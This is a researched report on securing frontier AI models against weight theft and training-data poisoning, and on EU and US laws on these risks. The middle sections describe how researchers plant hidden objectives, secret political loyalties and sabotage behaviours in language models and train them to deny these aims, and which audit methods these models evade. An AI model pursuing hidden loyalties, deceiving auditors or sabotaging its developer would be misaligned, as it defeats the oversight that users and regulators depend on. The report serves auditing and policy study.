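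Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five sanctioned entities. The sanctions are a government decision and don't reverse the court's finding about his intentions. The case proves that an insider stole AI secrets for a business in China, but not that he did so for the Chinese state.

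Ding's lawyer argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of employees had access to them. "Google chose openness over security," he said. The jury rejected this defence, but restrictions on staff access are meant to prevent the wide access he described.

No state appears to be publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. It attributed neither leak to a state. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no state has succeeded. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never been disclosed by victims or governments, and skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. A spy service would also have good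 reason to run a stolen model privately instead of publishing it.

### Whether stronger protection is worth the cost

Rosen and RAND both accept that stronger protection would slow research. Staff would wait for approvals, lose access to convenient tools and work on isolated machines, while competitors with weaker security moved faster. RAND's SL4 would reduce productivity considerably more than SL3, and some SL5 measures would take years to build.

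A rough calculation shows when the delay might be worthwhile. If stronger security slowed a company's research by 10%, it would lose about 36 days a year. If a theft would cost the company a six-month lead over a rival, or about 182 days, the break-even point is

36 ÷ 182 ≈ 20%

On these assumed numbers, the measures would save the company as much time as they take if they cut the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points. That is hard to achieve, and many companies would probably judge their yearly risk to be below 20 percent already. But the calculation includes only the company's lead, not the harm to everyone else if a state or a criminal group runs a dangerous model without safeguards.

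That omission is the main argument for Neuberger's view that the government should compel the companies to do more. A company pays for all of its security but bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it will tend to spend too little. Nicholas Leiserson, a policy expert at the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that the labs are deciding by themselves how much risk society should accept. A legal duty would also put careful companies at less of a competitive disadvantage, because their rivals would have to slow down too. Existing laws impose some duties to protect weights, but requiring a particular RAND level would go further.

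Anthropic replies that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and that the government has to take part. This is partly self-serving, since it would move some of the burden to taxpayers, but RAND and Rosen agree that the government is needed. Even a company that buys better locks and hires more guards can't order intelligence agencies to reveal which of its suppliers a foreign state has infiltrated. The government could reasonably require SL3 now and set a date for SL4, since companies can do much of that work themselves. Requiring SL5 would make little sense unless companies also received classified intelligence and equipment they cannot buy.

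Another objection is that thieves gain less than these arguments assume, because competitors soon catch up and some publish their weights. ai.rud.is observes that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users, while anyone can get GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the blog considers equally capable. The blog presents this comparison as an opinion, without measurements. If the models are equally capable, stealing Mythos 5 would hardly be worth the trouble. RAND makes the related point that there is no reason to guard copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

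The objection is stronger for released models than for unreleased ones. A spy who gets into a developer's network can take the newest model before competitors have anything similar. If open-weight models take six months to catch up, a theft that takes 100 seconds gives the thief a lead of almost six months, while one that takes 116 days gives a lead of a little over two. Limits on outbound data can therefore reduce the value of a theft even when nobody detects it.

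Theft may also become more attractive as developers make it harder to copy a model in other ways. Anthropic argues in its August report that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation (training an imitation on a model's answers) make it more expensive to extract a model's abilities through ordinary use. Developers therefore need to strengthen these defences and the security of the weights together.

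## A blind audit of a model with a planted objective

Someone who gains access to a model's weights can change them instead of copying them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors would notice. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and four other teams, who weren't told what it was, tried to find it. The three teams that had the weights and samples of the training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Later tests suggest that an aim planted by a real attacker could be much harder to find.

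### How the researchers planted the aim

During fine-tuning, a reward model scores a language model's answers. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models even when this made its answers worse for the user.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) outlines the three stages of the model's training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, one of these biases was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to act on the biases. Finally, they tried to trick it into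 revealing its aim and trained it not to reveal it.

The researchers left a few of the biases out of the fine-tuning, so the model had seen descriptions of them but had never been trained to exploit them. In the replication with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the model exploited these biases too. It had apparently learned a general aim, not just a set of specific behaviours. An attacker would want the same result, because nobody can list in advance every situation in which a hidden aim might be useful.

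### What access the teams had

The auditors knew that the model had a hidden objective. Marks told VentureBeat that such audits took human teams "a few days".

Four teams are too few to prove that auditors need access to a model's internals, though the result is usually taken as proof of this. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The three successful teams had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which of the two they needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes their success largely to the samples of training data.

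Anthropic later gave the same task to an automated auditor, which it could run many times with different tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to solving it. This is better evidence for the value of access than one team's failure, although Anthropic had also used the task to develop the auditor.

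### How the auditors found it

Auditors can search training data by meaning. Software converts each document into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts about similar things, and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. An auditor who notices the model adding chocolate to a soup could search for "why an AI would add chocolate to recipes" and find a document about reward models. Searching for similar documents could then reveal the other biases and the aim that connects them.

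Questioning the model directly was much less useful, because the researchers had trained it to deny having the aim. But this training covered only what the model wrote as the assistant. Auditors who control the raw text given to a model can make it write the user's next message instead, and this sometimes revealed the aim. They can also have it continue a passage that describes the assistant's odd behaviour from an outside point of view.

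In the original experiment, 1.2% of the generated user messages revealed information about the biases, as did 11.4% of the outside descriptions. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer, an auditor would need about

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.012) ≈ 250 user messages

or about 25 outside descriptions. A computer can generate either number in minutes. However, both methods almost completely failed on the replicated model, even though Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had not trained it specifically to resist them. Auditors therefore can't count on either one.

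A sparse autoencoder lets auditors look for the aim inside the model. Each of the model's activations plays a part in many different concepts. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a set of activations, x, as a sum of simpler components:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each a is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Training keeps the sum close to x while pushing nearly all the strengths to zero. A researcher can then read the passages where a pattern is strongest and work out what it represents.

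In the 2025 audit, auditors found the invented documents by following components related to reward model biases. United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* notes that this method worked in some cases where searching the data had failed, but that in others a search could have given similar results.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one component in their model that became active when it recommended films for no reason, wrote whole numbers with decimal points or encouraged users to vote. These habits have nothing in common except the planted objective. The researchers already knew the objective when they looked, and they acknowledge that the component might not have led a blind team to it.

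### Secret loyalties

Seeking high scores from a reward model is a convenient objective for an experiment, but a person who tampers with a model would more likely want it to serve their own interests. A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. Such a model might recommend one businessman's companies slightly too often when it helps officials compare bids.

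Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) set out the most serious version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems take over much of that work, a person they are secretly loyal to will need far fewer human accomplices. Because developers use existing models to build new ones, a loyal model could also pass its loyalty on to its successors, until governments and armed forces were using models that shared it.

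The people who control training, including a company's own leaders, are best placed to plant a loyalty in a model. An engineer with enough access or an intruder could also try.

Developers already rely on their models in the way this argument requires. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to generate training data, write research code and help assess newly trained models (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). But nobody has shown a loyalty passing through several generations of models, and each new generation gives the developer another chance to discover it.

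An attacker would also have difficulty keeping the training secret. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told VentureBeat that planting the aim in the 2025 model had been somewhat difficult, taking several months and requiring the team to invent new techniques. Marks said it would be difficult without practically unlimited access to the training process. The team also had its employer's support, whereas a lone engineer would have to do similar work without colleagues noticing the computing time, the unusual data or the altered model. Company leaders could hide the work more easily by giving it an innocent explanation, but they would probably still need help from technical staff.

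Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, have since shown that a limited loyalty is possible. Their models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to activate the loyalty, but at most once in 100 conversations of the same kind about a different politician.

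This is still far from a model that could help with a coup. The loyalty applied to only one kind of conversation, and the models took much longer to learn it than an ordinary backdoor. Lamerton and Roger planted such a backdoor in the same way with fewer than 1,000 examples. A broader loyalty would require the model to recognise opportunities its trainer had not foreseen and to judge when acting on them might expose it. Stronger models may be better at this, but no one has publicly demonstrated one that has learned to do it for a person's benefit.

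### Looking for a loyalty without knowing whom it serves

Lamerton and Roger tested their models with five kinds of questioning, including the user-message method from the 2025 audit. They wrote some prompts as if the auditor knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, and others as if the auditor also knew which situations activated it. Without the politician's name, the methods never revealed the loyalty in 450 attempts on each model.

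Giving the auditor the name helped a little. Direct questioning then revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model. The name hardly helped with models trained on a smaller share of poisoned examples. No method succeeded on those models in more than 3% of attempts, although the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the conversations meant to activate it.

An auditor who knows exactly what to look for can also seem to find it in a clean model. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the situation, it drew apparently loyal behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of its audits and from the untrained version of that model in 70%. Auditors can guard against this by testing a clean model in the same way and by substituting other politicians' names. In a separate test of the mid-sized model with such substitutions, the loyalty appeared in 18%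 of attempts with the right name and 4% to 8% with the others.

Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were. This identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than at higher shares. At 3%, a random sample of 100 would contain about three poisoned examples on average. At 0.01%, only about 1% of samples that size would contain any, so the developer would have to check far more of the data. That is feasible for a small fine-tuning dataset but expensive for pretraining.

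### Automated auditors

Human auditors can't repeat a blind test once they know the answer, and few people have the skills to take part. Researchers have therefore built AI agents that prompt a model, use the same tools as human auditors and report suspected problems.

Anthropic's first investigating agent solved the 2025 task in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early theory and stop considering others. When the company ran many agents at once and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Another agent was designed to hold hundreds of conversations and look for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the conversations it flagged.

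In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained the models not to admit them. Some behaviours sounded harmless, such as constant flattery, while others included inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it could name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

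| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, with another model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the auditor chose, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
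| A change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Extra tools often distracted the agent and made it do worse. The "honesty" adjustment made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve dramatic opportunities for sabotage, although Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents the tool as a way to test models in many different scenarios. Agents that read Petri's summaries spent less time exploring for themselves.

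Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. Some models gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in one such model in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in eight with sparse autoencoders. The methods that used another model to continue text or complete an answer each succeeded in 15.

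The best tools in *AuditBench* did not examine the model's internals, which seems to contradict the lesson of the 2025 audit. But the agents could not search the training data, which had been so useful to the human teams. The best tools also require control over the raw text the model receives, which commercial services often don't give customers. An outside auditor with an ordinary account could be limited to a result close to the 35.5% in the first row.

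The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the agents' success as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that learned from documents describing their behaviour and had the weaker training against confession. They succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models that learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training. On this harder group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

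The model in the 2025 audit had also read documents describing its aim, so it may have been one of the easier models to audit. That would help explain why three human teams found the aim within days. But Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used a small model as the investigator, and a stronger one might do considerably better.

### What a real attacker would do differently

The auditors in these experiments knew that researchers might have planted something. In an ordinary audit, the developer doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide what a clean result means. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has planted an aim. If the audit would find such an aim 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to

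(0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%

If the audit's success rate is 22.2%, as it was for the hardest models in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the aim only to about 8%. If the audit cannot find the aim, a clean result does not lower the chance at all.

The researchers also helped the auditors in a way an attacker would not. In 2025 they supplied samples of the data they had used, including documents that explained the planted aim. An insider who can alter a training run may also be able to delete the incriminating examples from the auditors' copy. Similarly, former colleagues say the intern at ByteDance concealed changes to files by restoring their original modification dates.

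Data access is therefore useful only if the auditors can confirm that they have the real data, for instance by checking it against hashes recorded before training. They also need the record of training runs and saved versions of the model, because an intruder might fine-tune the weights on data that never entered the developer's systems. They could then compare the final model with a clean version saved before the intrusion.

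Attackers have disadvantages too. An outsider can't practise against the developer's private tests, and an insider who does may leave traces in the logs. The experiments also gave auditors little time, whereas a developer can spend weeks on an important model and re-examine it when new methods appear, if it has kept the data.

The models in these tests may have been unusually easy to audit because Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted the behaviours through narrow fine-tuning. They note that this method changes only a small and fairly recognisable part of a model's internals. An aim that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely. This is less of a concern if the attacker is a hurried intruder, who would probably also use a short round of fine-tuning, than if the attacker controlled training from the start.

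Taylor and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from blind games. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes their search for models that deliberately did badly on tests. One team examined ten models, too few to estimate how often its methods would work. Some methods looked promising only after the team had learned which models were underperforming, and Taylor and colleagues warn that this is poor evidence that the methods would have worked in a blind test.

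### Who audits a model before release

Developers' own staff have the most access and do much of this work. Anthropic carried out such an audit before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and before releasing several later models. Treutlein and colleagues tested a shorter version of the procedure on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model. Sam Bowman, who normally has the same role in the company's audits, then had two hours to decide which models had been trained for sabotage. He classified all five correctly.

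The agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, but the average scores obscured it. If 20 conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

Finding the saboteurs was easier than finding a secret loyalty, because the researchers had not trained them to hide their behaviour from auditors and some stated their intentions outright. The test shows that Anthropic's procedure can catch a model that openly damages the company's work, and that a person still has to read the conversations.

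An internal team also has a conflict of interest if the suspect is a senior colleague, because the auditors may depend on that person for their jobs. The head of a company could direct them elsewhere, limit the data they see or keep their report private. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially concerned about models with loyalties to people at the top.

The UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, largely for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A planted loyalty needn't affect those abilities, so these tests could miss it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that in the sandbagging game, access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify the underperforming ones. Institutes that want to look for planted aims would therefore need more access than an ordinary user has.

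In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators from outside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could in principle have nearly the access that the successful teams had in 2025. To search for a planted objective, they would need the weights, the real training data and the records of who changed them, as well as freedom to publish findings that embarrass the company. With only an office and an ordinary account, they would be in nearly the same position as the team that failed.

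There may also be too few people to do the work. Fortune (2026) notes that most experts in the safety of leading models work for the companies that build them, and argues that independent verification should become a separate field, like financial auditing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders assess developers' security practices as well as safety. An audit for planted aims should cover both, because records of who could alter a training run may reveal tampering that questioning the model does not.

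Outside auditors also increase the number of people a spy could target. Developers can limit this risk, as they can with staff, by providing tools that don't let anyone copy the weights. The auditors would then have to check that those tools show them the actual model and data, since the person they are investigating may control the machines.

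## What the EU AI Act and US state laws require

The EU AI Act and three US state laws require leading AI developers to protect their models before release, but they cover stolen weights much more fully than poisoned data. California's and New York's laws don't mention poisoned training data, and the EU Act article that mentions it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers mostly decide for themselves how much security is enough, and of the three states, only Illinois will require annual independent audits.

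### High-risk systems under Article 15

The AI Act regulates AI systems based on how people use them, and has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A high-risk system is one that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists the attacks that security measures must prevent, detect and respond to "where appropriate". These attacks include data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) and attacks on confidentiality.

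A company that builds on a downloaded model, for example by turning an open-weight model into a hiring tool, has to deal with any backdoor that someone else planted in the model. No test can show that a model is free of backdoors, so the company would probably have to show that it took sensible steps, such as accepting only the official file, searching for triggers and limiting what the tool can do.

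Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An employee who misuses legitimate access is arguably not a third party. But the article's list of poisoning attacks isn't limited to third parties, so it probably covers insiders who corrupt a dataset.

None of these duties is binding yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a package of amendments had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

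### General-purpose models under Article 55

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 520 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.4 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The largest model in the 250-document experiment took about 2 × 10²², or one five-hundredth of the threshold.

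The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has one sentence on security, which requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The article doesn't mention poisoning or define "adequate". *Recital 114*, an introductory passage in the Act reproduced by the European Commission, adds that providers should test a model, particularly before first putting it on the market.

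These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In late August 2026 it sent requests for information about security practices. A request may lead to an investigation, but it isn't a finding that a company broke the law.

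### What the Code of Practice adds

The 2025 Code of Practice explains in detail how a developer can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act* page describes the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show this another way.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, commits each signatory to setting a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and an outside team of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. That team is close to the attacker in RAND's SL3. The Code doesn't mention nation-states, so a developer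 has to protect against them only if it counts them among the "other expected threat actors".

For unreleased weights, the Code lists specific measures:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
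- restricted physical access, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices

Other measures limit how fast data can leave through software that uses the weights and require the company to review who has access at least every six months. A company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The Code devotes far less space to sabotage. Its measure against sabotage of training is to check training data "for indications of tampering", without saying how, how often or how much of the data. Such checks would not have covered the altered copies of PyTorch or the damaged weights in a shared directory that former colleagues described at ByteDance. The Code calls for background checks only on staff and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights or the systems that protect them. Contractors who write training examples usually have no such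 access, so a developer could follow the Code without checking the people best placed to poison its fine-tuning data.

The Code also exempts a model from all its security commitments if at least one downloadable model is more capable. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but much less for sabotage, because a poisoned model can harm its users even if a stronger one exists.

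Before releasing a model, the developer must assess its systemic risks and judge them acceptable. It must also write a Model Report that describes its Security Goal and its defences, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The developer normally submits this report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version first. The Office may therefore read the details of a model's security after customers have started using it.

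### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled in significant part on the other two. The table shows how each law relates to security.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
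| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with revenue over $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers, with revenue over $500 million |
| Security the framework must describe | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection of unreleased weights, "in detail" | Cybersecurity |
| What the developer publishes | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit |
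| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; Attorney General can sue | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | Independent auditor every year; Attorney General can sue |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

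California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's, so the model with 520 billion parameters would fall under the EU rules but not under either state's. The laws also leave out suppliers such as Mercor and LiteLLM, which would have duties only if they trained large models of their own.

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it protects "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers an intruder who copies the weights and an employee who secretly retrains them. It probably doesn't cover someone who plants text on the web, because the developer itself changes the weights when it trains on that text, and the training is authorised. "Unreleased" seems to describe the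 weights, so the clause should also protect a model that customers can use but not download.

The law sets no minimum level of security. A developer chooses what to promise in its framework, but must then follow it and can face a penalty for breaking it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded slightly more strictly, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the protection of weights, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" that protection. New York also requires large developers to file a statement with the state naming their owners and contacts for officials. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office can write further rules, so New York could later require more.

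California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, or leads to a catastrophe as the laws define it. One such catastrophe is a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision and that causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a foreign government copied a developer's best model and used it without causing such harm, the developer would not have to tell California or New York. Under the EU Code, it would have to send an initial report within five days of learning of the theft.

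Illinois differs most in requiring independent audits. From 2028, an outside auditor with technical expertise must assess each year whether a large developer has met its obligations and whether its internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

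Crowell & Moring says the audits examine the models' risks and mitigations, which suggests a broader review than the compliance audit Skadden describes. An auditor who checks only compliance might confirm that a company searched its training data, as its framework promised, without asking whether the search could have found anything.

Whistleblowers provide another check, since an employee may know about tampering that a company hasn't disclosed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law doesn't protect them. Illinois and California both require an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although the article presents these as an advance on California's law, SB 53. SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an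 engineer who happened to notice altered training code would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $3 million penalty is only 0.015% of revenue. The EU's 3% penalty would be $600 million.

### Voluntary guidance

The most specific official advice on training data, *AI Data Security*, has no legal force. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published it with American and foreign partners in May 2025, and it directly covers data poisoning, including attacks that involve buying expired domains listed in a dataset. It recommends that organisations use trusted sources, record the provenance of their data, check files against cryptographic hashes and sign datasets digitally. Much the same measures would have helped in the cases of poisoned web pages and compromised suppliers, and they have the same limits here.

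The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader and vaguer. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. If the companies keep to it, it could still bring in outside auditors before Illinois requires them in 2028.

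### Three hundred poisoned documents

Suppose a developer discovers a week before release that its model was pretrained on 300 poisoned documents. The developer is large enough to fall under every law, has signed the EU Code and plans to sell the model in the EU and all three states. Nobody has been hurt. Assume for simplicity that all the laws are in full effect.

| Rule | Duties that arise | Duties that don't |
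|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | None, unless the model is for a high-risk system, whose maker must then deal with the poisoning | Reporting the discovery |
| Article 55 and the Code | Assess the risk, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable | Filing a serious incident report |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Follow the company's own framework, and make no misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Reporting the discovery, removing the documents or delaying release |
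| SB 315 | Probably the same, with an auditor who can later check | Probably the same |
| CISA guidance and the accord | None | All of the above |

The EU rules require the most, but the requirements depend on what the poison does. If a trigger makes the model write gibberish, the risk is probably not systemic. If it switches off the model's refusal to help with biological weapons, the risk is almost certainly systemic, and the developer can't release the model until it has dealt with the problem. A week before release, the developer is unlikely to know which kind of trigger its model has, or whether the poisoned documents had any effect.

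The Code suggests that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most model evaluations. A developer one week from release would therefore have to postpone it by about three weeks to test the model properly for this new danger. The Code doesn't specify a delay for this situation, but the developer would struggle to justify calling the risk acceptable without investigating it.

The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches probably wouldn't apply, even if an employee had planted the documents. It covers breaches involving the model itself, such as the theft of its weights, and a corrupted dataset doesn't fit that wording well. The discovery might count as a "near miss", an event that could have led to a serious incident but didn't. The Code treats near misses as a possible reason to update a Model Report, but sets no separate deadline for reporting them.

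In California and New York, the developer could legally release the model on schedule and never mention the documents, unless it had promised otherwise in its framework. It would have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its public report, but it could leave out the subject of tampering. If it wrote there that it had found no sign of tampering, it would risk a penalty for a false statement.

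The public would therefore get no warning under the law in the most likely version of this case. Other developers might get none either, which matters because the same web pages may be in their data. A duty to report confirmed poisoning confidentially would fix this, and the developer would only have to pass on the pages' addresses and the suspected trigger.

### Whether disclosure makes models safer

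The disclosures these laws require could help attackers. Someone trying to steal model weights could use information about how often a company inspects its networks, and someone trying to poison training data could use information about which filters it applies. California and New York reduce this risk by letting developers redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity, as long as they explain why and keep the full text for five years. Both states also exempt incident reports from public records requests. The remaining public information is usually too general to help a capable attacker, who already assumes, for example, that a leading developer encrypts its weights.

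The criticism that the laws reward paperwork is harder to answer, because a company can be penalized for falling short of ambitious promises but not for keeping modest ones. A cautious lawyer would advise vague promises. Some industry critics of regulation also wanted fewer such duties. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a comment on a draft of the EU Code in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for reports only after major changes in a model's risk. It also opposed giving outside evaluators unrestricted access and preferred alternatives such as external research and bug bounties.

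Those alternatives work for flaws that an outsider can find, but not for poisoned data or a badly guarded copy of the weights, which are visible only from inside the company. In the blind audit, the team that could only question the model failed to find the planted aim. Without some legal duty, the public has to trust a developer's claims about its security or wait for a leak. The reported RAND ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic came from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper, even though California's law was already in force.

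That episode also shows how little the published frameworks reveal. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. Independent verification is the better answer to both objections, because an auditor or regulator can read the details that would help an attacker while the public sees only the conclusion. But for this to work, the auditor has to judge whether the security is good enough as well as whether the company kept its promises. A state could make that possible by writing a minimum standard into the law. Protection against the attacker described in the Code, with ten professionals and €1 million, would be a reasonable starting point.
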